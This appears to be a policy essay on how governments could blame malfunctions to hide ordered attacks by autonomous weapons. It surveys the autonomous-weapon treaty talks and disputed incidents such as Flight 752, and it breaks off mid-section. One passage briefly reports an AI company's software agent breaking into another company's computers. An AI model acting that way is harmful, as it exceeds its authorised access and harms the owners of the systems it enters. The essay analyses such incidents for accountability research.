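# Deniability and False Blame When Autonomous Systems Cause Harm

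## What human-control rules require and what an incident leaves unknown

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Software agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computer networks with little supervision, can do comparable harm when they break into other systems. In both cases, people outside the operation often cannot tell whether somebody ordered the harm or the system malfunctioned. This uncertainty lets a government that ordered a forbidden attack blame a malfunction. It also means that a government can be punished for an attack it never ordered if its system malfunctions.

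Many governments want human-control rules, which are laws, treaty terms or pledges that require a person to decide on, or be able to stop, certain uses of force or other grave acts by an autonomous system. An incident is an event in which such a system harms someone or enters a place where it had no right to be. How well these rules work depends a good deal on whether outsiders can tell if an incident was a breach or an accident.

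### One strike, five histories

Take an invented case. An armed drone takes off in one country, flies eleven kilometres into its neighbour and hits a fuel depot, killing four workers. Radar operators tracked it, residents filmed it, and the police have the wreckage. At least five histories fit everything they know:

- An officer ordered it. Someone entered the depot's coordinates, or picked the depot out on a video screen, and sent the drone there.
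- Nobody ordered this strike, but somebody chose settings that made one like it likely. The commander drew a search area whose edge ran over the border, set the software to attack any large fuel vehicle, and gave the drone no time at which to break off. Commanders might do this in haste, or because they would like the result without having to order it.
- The machine failed. Its navigation drifted, or its image-recognition software took a tanker lorry for a missile launcher. If the government running the drone was keeping the rule, this is an honest malfunction: a failure that nobody ordered, in a system run by a party that was keeping the rule.
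- A third party interfered. Somebody broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, which shifted the drone's computed position by several kilometres, or an intruder took over its control link.
- Two machines interacted in a way that nobody planned. The neighbour's automatic jammer cut the drone's radio link, the lost link triggered a routine for attacking the nearest transmitter, and the depot had a transmitter on its roof. Every component worked as its makers had specified.

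The film and the crater look the same each time because guidance software steered the airframe into the depot and the warhead went off in every case. The histories differ in what happened earlier, in a command post, a settings file or somebody else's transmitter. These causes can also combine. If a drone with no time limit loses its way under jamming, the missing time limit and the outside party's jamming both contributed to the deaths, and people will argue about which mattered more.

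### Whose drone it was, and why it struck

Investigators of the depot strike have two separate jobs. The first, actor attribution, is to find out whose system caused the incident. The second, cause attribution, is to find out whether the cause was an order, a setting, a malfunction, outside interference or an interaction between systems.

Investigators can establish who launched the drone without learning why it hit the depot. If the launching government admits on the first evening that the drone was its own, actor attribution is complete, but all five histories remain possible. The admission may do the government little harm, since only one of the five includes an order to hit the depot. The reverse can also happen, at least in principle. If the police recover an unmarked drone with the depot's coordinates and photograph in its memory, an accident is hard to believe, but they still have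 no idea who sent it. Third-party interference connects the two questions, because investigators who show that false signals diverted the drone know its owner but must then find out who sent the signals.

The victim, meaning the party harmed, which must decide whether to punish or retaliate, can go wrong on either count. Treating an honest malfunction as a deliberate attack is a false alarm. Blaming the wrong party for an attack that did occur is misidentification. (Who must answer in law when nobody can prove the cause is a separate question again.)

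### How much the machine decides

Which facts are missing after an incident depends partly on how much of the attack the machine handled. Under remote operation, a pilot at a control station watches the drone's video, picks the target and fires. Software may keep the aircraft level and on course, but it does not choose targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) uses such drones to illustrate that a military drone need not be an autonomous weapon.

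Automated guidance in the last seconds of flight gives software a little more control. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen and the software tracks its image, so the drone can finish its run even if jamming cuts the radio link close to the target. A person chose the target, but nobody can call the drone off once the link is gone. If the software switches from the marked lorry to the bus beside it, the operator may not find out until later.

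When a weapon selects targets with full autonomy, a person supplies a description of the target, an area and a length of time. The software searches the area and attacks when sensor data match the description. According to Anews, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, designed decades before the current AI boom, circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters that it detects.

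This changes what an investigator can learn from a missing order. In a remotely operated strike, a person should have chosen the specific target, so if nobody did, a fault or an intruder becomes much more likely. Nobody makes that choice in a fully autonomous strike, even when everything goes to plan, so it is not unusual to find that nobody told the drone to hit the depot. The useful question is whether a careful commander would have set that area, target description and time limit, and the investigator needs the settings to answer it.

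### What the rules ask of people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

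The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction. It classifies a weapon as autonomous if the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A homing missile that pursues only targets an operator has picked counts as semi-autonomous.

The directive requires less human control than its reputation suggests. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige anyone to approve each strike. A commander can exercise that judgement earlier, when deciding where to release the weapon and against what. Outside some exempt categories, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The weapon must also complete its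 attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or seek further input from an operator. A drone that roamed over a border with no time limit would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but only someone who had seen its settings could confirm that it had no limit.

Governments have come closest to a shared text in a group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can kill. The definition excludes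 cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing.

Before the group adopted the report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put his reading of that exception on record. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. If the planners name only a class of targets and the software picks among them, the system still meets the definition. The exception covers a group of targets that the planners have identified themselves, such as one particular formation.

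The report also lists ways to keep people in charge. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), proposes that states should put the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, including by learning in flight. Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted version requires states to provide for stopping or disabling the weapon only as far as feasible. A government whose operators could not recall the drone from the depot may therefore have fully complied with that measure.

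Even states that accepted this text read it differently. Türkiye told the group that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia, at a preparatory meeting the following week, called human control important and said that states should choose its forms and methods. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States had already objected in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the laws of war. The US directive is compatible with that objection because it is internal policy, which Washington can rewrite and which gives other countries no right to complain.

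These differences determine what counts as a violation. If a commander can exercise control by choosing the area and target type, a government that lets software pick every target inside the area has followed the rule. But if control requires approval of each strike, the same flight is a violation. The depot's owners and its attackers could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the rule.

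### Where the treaty talks stand

The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but states have no protocol specifically for them. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without an agreement to negotiate one. It endorsed the experts' September text and gave them two years to develop an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts must recommend whether that instrument should become a binding protocol, and they report to the convention's members in 2028.

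Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, but the conference only allowed drafting to continue.

The wording is a compromise between very different proposals. The United States had proposed a non-binding text with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could put it into effect at once and revise it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries asked for a draft protocol in 2027 and 25 days of meetings that year to write it. The group was given ten days of meetings a year and was not told whether its text should be legally binding.

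Most states supported negotiating a treaty. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. Even if a protocol were adopted, it would bind only the states that joined it. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 member states by May 2026.

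ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. On 24 November, its president argued at the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). The speech did not change the mandate. The experts' next session begins on 1 March 2027, and the convention's members next meet that November.

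### Why compliance is hard to see

Even if the experts produce a binding protocol and the country that launched the drone joins it, its neighbour would struggle to check whether it complied. Many arms-control treaties limit objects, so an inspector can count missile launchers or watch a crew destroy mines, but a human-control rule limits how a weapon is used. A technician can change a setting or load an update that lets an aircraft attack without a person approving each attack, and the aircraft will look the same as before.

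Procedure is even harder to observe. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each of many alerts formally makes every decision, but may in practice accept whatever the software proposes. The experts' text calls for states to guard against this tendency, which engineers call automation bias. An outsider would have to watch operators in the control room to measure it.

The September definition helps investigators a little because it depends on a system's capability, which a specialist might be able to establish from a captured drone with intact software. But the definition excludes targets that people chose themselves, so investigators also need to know what the planners decided before launch, and the government under suspicion holds that record. The strike may fall outside the definition if an officer chose the depot and set the hour, but it falls inside if the officer entered only "fuel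 vehicles" and an area.

Governments have offered little access to such records. Türkiye asked the September meeting to note that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The December 2025 draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. Public information does not always show how far people were involved in a given attack, according to Anews. A government can therefore remove the person from the decision without any outward sign, and a government that kept the person involved cannot readily prove it.

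## The malfunction excuse and the violations it can hide

The government that launched the drone can explain the four deaths at the fuel depot by saying that the software failed. A claim that the machine failed and nobody ordered the harm is a malfunction excuse, whether or not it is true. A violator, meaning a party that secretly breaks a human-control rule or orders a forbidden attack, could make the same claim as an honest government explaining a real fault. Governments made similar denials long before they had autonomous weapons, and the history of those denials gives some idea of when the malfunction excuse might work.

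### Denying the act and denying the order

A party has plausible deniability when it can deny its part in an act and the available evidence does not refute the denial. The classic version comes from American covert action. On 18 June 1948, in directive NSC 10/2, the National Security Council told the newly founded CIA to conduct covert operations. According to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the directive required planners to hide American responsibility from outsiders, so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them".

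In 1975, a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. Its *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* describes how deniability, which was meant to protect the country and its agents, had come to conceal the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. Subordinates left things out of their reports so that their superiors could deny knowing about them. A committee that approved covert operations acted as a "circuit breaker", keeping decisions out of the Oval Office. Officials talked in euphemisms, and a president could hint at what he wanted without saying it, or miss a hint about what the CIA was planning.

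This made it hard to establish afterwards who had intended what. *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*, a press report of the time, says that the senators could not establish that any president had directly ordered a killing, but held that the president should have known about the plots. Formal procedures helped little because officials sometimes bypassed them. President Nixon, for example, told the CIA not to consult the approving committee about one operation. An investigator who finds no order in a drone unit's files has the same difficulty, because setting a wide search area, like hinting, can bring about an attack that no one explicitly ordered.

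A government can deny authorship ("that drone was not ours") or deny intent ("it was ours, but nobody ordered the strike"). The deniability sought in NSC 10/2 was mainly about authorship. A president who blames a rogue subordinate and a government that blames its software both deny intent. A government that claims a malfunction usually admits that the machine was its own (actor attribution) but disputes what caused the harm (cause attribution).

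For a government trying to hide a violation, blaming a machine has some advantages over blaming a subordinate, who could be cross-examined or later publish a memoir. When a machine is blamed, the main evidence is data, which the government often holds. But anyone who recovers a crashed drone may be able to read its memory, whereas a loyal officer can keep a secret.

Governments can also try both denials in turn. A spokesman might first say that the drone was foreign and then, after the police find the government's serial numbers on it, say that it malfunctioned, but by then the public knows that the first statement was false.

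### Denials that nobody believes

A denial can be useful even when it is not believable. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that many well-known covert operations were open secrets. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing, American newspapers described the training of Cuban exiles. President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen.

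Cormac and Aldrich therefore distinguish whether outsiders can see who is behind an operation from whether the sponsor admits it, two questions that the American definition combined. British officials had made a similar distinction by 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it, and "deniable" if there was evidence of Britain's part but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. By that definition, deniability depends on politics as well as evidence.

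A denial that convinces nobody can still be useful, partly because the other side may not want a fight either. If both governments keep up the fiction, neither comes under the same pressure to escalate. Cormac and Aldrich call this tacit collusion. They give the example of February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and the lack of official acknowledgement helped to defuse the crisis. Denials also delay a response. An alliance such as NATO decides slowly, and the operation may achieve its aim while members argue over the facts. Cormac and Aldrich identify drawbacks too: rumours spread, the sponsor loses control over what others believe, and tension can rise in the longer run.

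These historical examples show that an unconvincing denial can be useful, but not how often it is. They also cannot include operations that stayed secret, as Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) explains the same record differently. He challenges accounts that start from risk and argues that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences on whom a government's power depends. If he is right, the audience that matters may be voters or generals at home, and the victim's doubts may matter less.

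Not all of this applies to machines. Cormac and Aldrich say that Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor could deter Iran only because Israel's denials were implausible. A government that blames faulty software weakens any such warning by saying it did not mean to attack. It also makes a claim that others can check, which it would avoid by refusing to comment. If a spokesman blames the navigation unit, somebody may ask to inspect it. Tacit collusion, however, works at least as well with a machine, because a victim that wants to avoid war can publicly accept that there was an accident, whatever its intelligence service thinks.

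### What a malfunction excuse needs

In another invented case, an uncrewed patrol boat rams and sinks a survey ship in waters that two countries claim, and the government that owns the boat says its collision-avoidance software failed. The government's chances of getting away with this excuse depend on how often such boats really fail, what the evidence shows, whether it had an obvious motive, and what its listeners would lose by calling it a liar.

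Suppose that in every 1,000 patrols near foreign ships, software faults cause four collisions and commanders order one. Before anyone examines the details, the chance that a given collision was an accident is 80 percent. If better-made boats have only one fault-caused collision in 10,000 patrols, and commanders order rammings as often as before, the chance falls to about 9 percent. A malfunction is therefore a more plausible excuse when the boats are unreliable, but it is awkward for an admiral who has assured parliament that they are safe. The accident record may also overstate how often faults cause collisions, because it counts false excuses that people accepted as malfunctions.

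The excuse also has to be consistent with the evidence. Suppose the boat changed course three times to stay with the ship, which would happen in nine out of ten ordered rammings but only one out of ten accidents. With the less reliable boats, the chance that the collision was an accident drops from 80 to about 31 percent. The government can still blame a malfunction, because faulty software might chase a ship. It would have much more trouble doing so if divers recovered a memory card showing that somebody had entered the ship's registration number as a target two hours before the collision. A vague excuse, such as "a technical fault", is harder to contradict than a detailed one, but it also gives people less reason to believe it.

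If the ship was looking for gas, and a minister had promised a week earlier to stop it, most people will suspect that the attack was ordered. They would be slower to suspect an order if the boat had sunk a ferry from its own port. But motive is weaker evidence than it looks, because navies send many of their patrol boats to disputed waters, so many genuine accidents will happen there. A pattern of attacks would be stronger evidence. If the boats patrol among ships of many nations and sink five in a year, all of them the rival's, bad software is a poor explanation.

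Finally, the government that lost the ship may prefer not to know. If it has a small navy and buys its winter gas from the other side, calling the sinking deliberate would force it either to retaliate or to let voters see it do nothing. It may therefore accept the malfunction explanation without believing it and ask for compensation. An opposition party two months before an election has a strong reason to call the same explanation an insult, even if a malfunction is the more likely cause.

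### The "perfect war crime"

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warned that a government might go further and call the error mathematically unavoidable. They were arguing against the promise that programmers could make weapons behave morally by writing the laws of war into their software.

Englert and colleagues start their argument from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. In their example, a robot guard inspects the software for a railway switch, written by an engineer with a bad record. The robot must keep her in custody if any input would ever make the software send a train into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The robot has the complete source code, and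 there is always a right answer.

No robot can always recognise dangerous switch software. The proof puts an arbitrary program, B, and its input inside a second program. Given an input *n* characters long, the second program runs B for *n* steps and throws the switch only if B has stopped by then. The second program always finishes quickly, but some input makes it throw the switch if, and only if, B eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

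The step from railway switches to war crimes takes several more premises:

1. In some situations one choice is clearly right, but no program can always identify it.
2. Computers control autonomous weapons, so these weapons will sometimes choose wrongly.
3. Nobody operates the weapon during the attack, and investigators may be unable to identify its owner or maker.
4. Some governments will exploit this by programming weapons to cross legal limits.
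5. If investigators do trace an attack, the government can call it "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception".

Englert and colleagues conclude that such weapons are an ideal tool for the "perfect crime". They call the excuse a misconstrued reference to the theorem.

The theorem is sound, but it is not enough to support the malfunction excuse. It proves that any checking program must fail on some inputs, but gives no reason to think that a particular strike was one of those cases. Englert and colleagues concede that such cases might be rare and contrived. A drone that mistakes a tanker lorry for a missile launcher has made an ordinary recognition error, which better testing might have prevented.

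The theorem also does not mean that a weapon must fire. Software that cannot always tell a lawful target from an unlawful one can hold fire unless it has established that the target is lawful, though it will then fail to attack some lawful targets. A government that programmed the weapon to attack in cases of doubt chose that behavior and cannot use the theorem to excuse it.

The premise that no person is answerable is also weak. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) points out that people buy these weapons, set their limits and send them out. It cites a claims commission that awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from Eritrean landmines. The mines had kept working without human oversight, but the commission still held Eritrea responsible. The comparison is limited because a mine that explodes underfoot has worked as its makers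 intended.

Englert and colleagues' examples of deniable proxies include the Bay of Pigs invasion, which newspapers had reported in advance, and the unidentified pro-Russian forces in Crimea in 2014. But Cormac and Aldrich use the Bay of Pigs and Russia's intervention in Ukraine as examples of implausible denials.

The remaining premise, that some governments would want this excuse and use it, is easy to believe. A spokesman could get the same result without citing the halting problem by saying that all software has bugs, which more people would understand.

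### Which excuse fits which breach

Blaming the machine is a good excuse for some violations, but it comes close to admitting others. This conclusion is based on the wording of human-control rules, not on past cases.

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every strike, and an officer orders a drone to hit a depot that he knows is a civilian site protected by the laws of war. He has followed the approval rule but broken the laws of war by choosing that target. If his government says that the software attacked the depot by itself, it denies the order but implies that a weapon fired without approval. It thereby admits to violating the treaty, unless it can add that a safety lock failed.

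Now suppose that nobody ordered the strike. To save time, the government had secretly let the software fire without approval, and the software hit the depot by mistake. The software did cause the strike, but the government cannot say so without revealing that it had removed human approval. It can instead blame a person, perhaps a sergeant who it says saw the alert and approved the wrong target. Or it can say that a permitted weapon malfunctioned, such as a homing missile that lost the lorry an operator had picked and followed another one.

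The simple malfunction excuse works again under a looser rule that only requires a person to choose the area, the type of target and the time limit. The government can then admit that the software picked the wrong lorry without admitting that it broke the rule. A treaty that requires approval of each strike leaves a violator with fewer explanations that don't admit a violation.

The same reasoning applies to reckless settings and to a drone that nobody can recall:

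| What the government did | An excuse that fits | What the excuse still admits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a forbidden attack | The software chose the target | A strike without approval, if the rule requires approval |
| Let software fire without the required approval | An operator made a mistake, or a permitted weapon broke | Poor training or maintenance |
| Drew the search area across the border | The navigation drifted, or somebody jammed it | A weapon that left its intended area |
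| Switched off the means of recalling the drone | The radio link failed | A recall system that did not work when operators needed it |

A violator will look for an exception in the rules. If the approval treaty let software fire by itself at incoming missiles, the government could say that the weapon had mistaken something for a missile, and might then avoid admitting any breach. But this is more specific than a vague claim of malfunction, so the neighbour may be able to disprove it with radar records showing that nothing was in the air.

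Machines also break in ways that have nothing to do with autonomy. A fin jams, or a remotely piloted drone loses power and falls on a house. A government can report such a fault without admitting anything about who or what chose the target. But hardware failure explains crashes and stray flights better than it explains precise strikes, because a broken part does not usually select a target. A drone with a jammed fin comes down somewhere along its path. It is unlikely to hit the only fuel depot in the district or follow a moving lorry round two corners.

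The hardest objection to answer is that a government may be glad to admit the smaller breach. If its neighbour would answer a deliberate attack with missiles but a missing approval with only a stiff diplomatic note, the government benefits from confessing to the missing approval. The mismatch between excuse and breach does not prevent this, but admitting a violation gives the neighbour grounds to demand inspections and makes the next malfunction harder to explain. Whether this deters cheating depends on how severely others punish the smaller breach.

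### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a fully autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. The programmers could not foresee what it would choose, and may have warned of its limits. The commander who sent it out could not control the choice. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow thought it would be wrong to use such weapons, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths.

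A responsibility gap is a problem of fairness that would remain even if the whole record of the attack were public, whereas the malfunction excuse depends on outsiders not having the facts. If an officer ordered the strike on the depot, he is to blame, so there is no gap, and the excuse fails once his order becomes public. But he benefits if people believe that autonomous weapons cause unlawful harm for which nobody is responsible, because they may then stop looking for him.

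The two problems are easily confused. An Oxford Political Review essay sets out the case that these weapons create an "accountability vacuum", and mentions both that developers, operators and machines share the decisions and that opaque software makes the cause of a failure hard to find. Shared decisions make it harder to say who deserves the blame, but a violator can exploit opaque software even when the blame would otherwise be clear, because it makes what happened harder to establish. The essay itself concludes that responsibility lies with the politicians and generals.

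People can also blame somebody who does not deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Her term describes how people may blame someone who had little control over what the system did. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

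A moral crumple zone reverses the malfunction excuse by blaming a person to protect the machine. A government that had secretly stopped requiring real approval would find the crumple zone more useful. It could leave the sergeant to approve an alert every four seconds, and his name would still be on the approval for the depot. To judge whether he had really made the decision, investigators would need to know how long he had to look at each target and how often he had refused one.

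## Incidents in which the cause was disputed

Governments have blamed incidents on faulty equipment, their own officers, enemy jamming and, in one case, the airliner that their forces had shot down. In 2026, an AI company had to explain why its software had broken into another company's computers.

Nobody has shown that any of the military systems in these incidents picked its own target. The American drone that came down in Iran in 2011 was an unarmed spy plane with operators on the ground. An Iranian operator decided to fire on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. India's BrahMos is a cruise missile, and the missile that fell on the Polish village of Przewodów was an air-defence interceptor. The drones that strayed into Poland, Finland and the Baltic states appear to have been flying to places that people had chosen. Only the software agents chose what to attack. The military cases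 are still useful because the victims, like the owners of the fuel depot, could see the damage, but the government responsible had the best evidence of why it happened.

### Two malfunctions announced by the owner

On 4 December 2011, Iran announced that it had shot down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone, near its eastern border. Nobody was hurt, so the harm was the intrusion. The NATO force in Afghanistan replied that operators had lost control of an unarmed American reconnaissance drone over western Afghanistan late the previous week. Iran had claimed more than a dozen such successes in recent years without producing any evidence, according to AIN's *Iran claims shootdown stealthy US drone* (2011). But four days after this announcement, Iranian television showed an almost intact aircraft.

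American officials were slow to accept that the drone shown on Iranian television was theirs. They first said that it might be a model, partly because their own imagery indicated that the drone they had lost had not landed in one piece. Later that day they called the evidence inconclusive, according to *Is U.S. Drone Shown on Iran TV Real?* (Raddatz and Martinez, 2011). They were firmer about the cause. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) said that the controllers had lost control and that there was "no indication of hostile activity". Iran attributed the loss to its electronic warfare unit.

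The Americans had one decent argument for a malfunction. Dawn (2011) reported that the drone's software was supposed to fly it back to base if the data link failed, so jamming the link should have sent it home. But this rules out only jamming. If the drone was navigating by satellite, false signals could have made it "return" to the wrong country. The intact airframe makes a missile hit unlikely, but the drone could have landed in that condition after either a capture or a fault that let it glide down.

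*U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011) cites officials who said that the drone had been working for the CIA and that it was unclear exactly where it had been flying. Iran said it had detected the drone 225 kilometres inside its territory. If the CIA had sent it there, the operators could have lost control exactly as NATO described, but the drone would already have been in Iranian airspace without permission. A government can therefore tell the truth about a malfunction and still use it to avoid explaining the mission.

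The United States and Iran never agreed on what brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran. The United States considered bombing the wreck or sending a team to recover it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. President Obama later asked for it back.

India also announced a malfunction, but later changed its explanation. On 9 March 2022, a BrahMos missile flew from an Indian air base and landed near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that it damaged a wall in a residential area and injured nobody. At 3,200 kilometres an hour, the speed given by The Tribune, the missile would have travelled from the border in a little over two minutes.

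Pakistan's military made the flight public the next day. On 11 March, India's defence ministry said that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance (UNB, *Three Indian Air Force officers sacked over missile 'misfire'*, 2022), and it ordered an inquiry. Pakistan rejected the statement (ARY News, *Brahmos missile misfire*, 2022). On 23 August, the Indian air force said that three officers had caused the launch by not following standard procedures. The government dismissed all three, including a commanding officer of the missile unit.

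Both explanations may be partly true, since a crew that skips a step can cause a fault. But India's March statement did not mention the people India later held responsible, and Pakistan could not have discovered their role for itself. Its military had tracked the missile and said that it came from the Sirsa area, headed for an Indian test range and then turned west, according to ThePrint (2022). Pakistan could not tell from that track whether a technician had made a mistake, an officer had ignored a checklist or somebody had wanted to see how its air defences would react.

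The dismissals are some evidence that India's account was honest. A government would not usually sack a group captain for obeying a secret order, because he might reveal it. But it might sack him if it needed someone to blame for faulty equipment, and Indian officers ran the inquiry.

### Iran's denial over Flight 752

Flight 752 left Tehran for Kyiv early on 8 January 2020. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq that night. The Guards' air defences shot the airliner down minutes after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board.

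Iran first blamed a mechanical fault in the plane. That explanation had some support on the first morning. DFRLab's *Denial, denial, confession* notes that Ukraine's early assessment also pointed to a fault, and flight-tracking sites showed only that the transponder had stopped sending at about 8,000 feet. But Iran repeated the explanation after others began to talk of a missile, and accused Western governments of lying, according to The Business Standard's *Iran admits it accidentally shot down Ukraine plane*. On 11 January, Iran admitted that its own forces had shot the plane down.

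Unlike most who claim a malfunction, Iran blamed the victims' aircraft rather than its own equipment, which would have meant there was no attacker to look for. The claim was a poor choice for a crash on land, where foreign investigators at the wreckage could find missile damage, and it lasted three days.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that an operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. He said the operator had messaged his commanders and fired after ten seconds without a reply, according to EA WorldView. In July 2020, Iran's civil aviation authority also blamed a misaligned missile guidance system and said that the operator had fired without authorisation, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). In March 2021, Iran again gave human error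 as the cause in its final conclusion, which Ukraine rejected, according to Al-Monitor (2021).

It took three days to establish who fired, and the reason was still in dispute after fourteen months. Iran's account may well be right. An air-defence crew expecting an American attack could easily have made this mistake, and it is hard to see what Iran would gain from destroying a plane carrying mostly Iranian passengers. But only the operator and the Guards' own records could confirm the ten-second wait or the failed message, and the government vouching for them had blamed a mechanical fault for the first three days.

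The reversal also hurt Iran's government at home. Hundreds of people gathered at universities in Tehran to protest the late admission and demand that officials stand trial, according to PBS's *Under pressure, Iran admits it shot down jetliner by mistake* (2020).

### A missile from the wrong side

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two workers at a grain dryer in Przewodów, six kilometres inside Poland. Suspicion fell on Russia. Poland's foreign minister summoned the Russian ambassador that night and demanded an immediate explanation, according to the encyclopedia article *2022 missile explosion in Poland*. President Duda was more careful, saying that nobody yet had evidence of who had fired the missile.

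By the next day, Poland and NATO had largely dropped the suspicion, saying they saw no sign of an intentional attack and that Ukrainian air defences had probably launched the missile, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Poland, NATO find no evidence of intentional Russian missile attack* (2022). A Polish presidential aide said on 17 November that a Ukrainian interceptor had apparently missed a Russian missile and then failed to self-destruct, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish official* (2022).

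Ukraine initially disagreed. DW's *Ukraine updates* (2022) reported that President Zelenskyy had no doubt that "this is not our missile", and that one of his senior officials claimed to have evidence of a "Russian trace" but did not produce it. Ukraine asked for access to the site. By 18 November, it had begun to correct its position because of information from Poland and the United States, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2022).

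Polish prosecutors concluded ten months later that the missile was a Ukrainian S-300 with a range of 75 to 90 kilometres, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* (2023). Russia also uses the S-300, but a missile with that range could not have reached eastern Poland from Russian-held territory hundreds of kilometres away. Even then, a Ukrainian official said that Kyiv's own commission had not reported and that "we are not to blame", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine does not consider investigation into Przewodów missile crash complete* (2023).

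Poland avoided misidentifying the missile because it fell in Poland, where Polish investigators could recover the pieces with American help. The cause was easier to accept than in the Iranian case because Ukraine had no apparent reason to bomb a Polish grain dryer. Once investigators identified the missile as Ukrainian, most people took it for an accident.

Zelenskyy said he was relying on reports from his military. He may have believed them, in which case his denial was false but not a lie. A government might not know where each of its interceptors landed during an air raid.

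### Drones off course, or sent

Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and the Polish government called the incursion deliberate less than a day later. Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, counted 19 breaches and said that Polish and NATO air forces believed the drones had not veered off course. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. The incursion damaged property but injured nobody.

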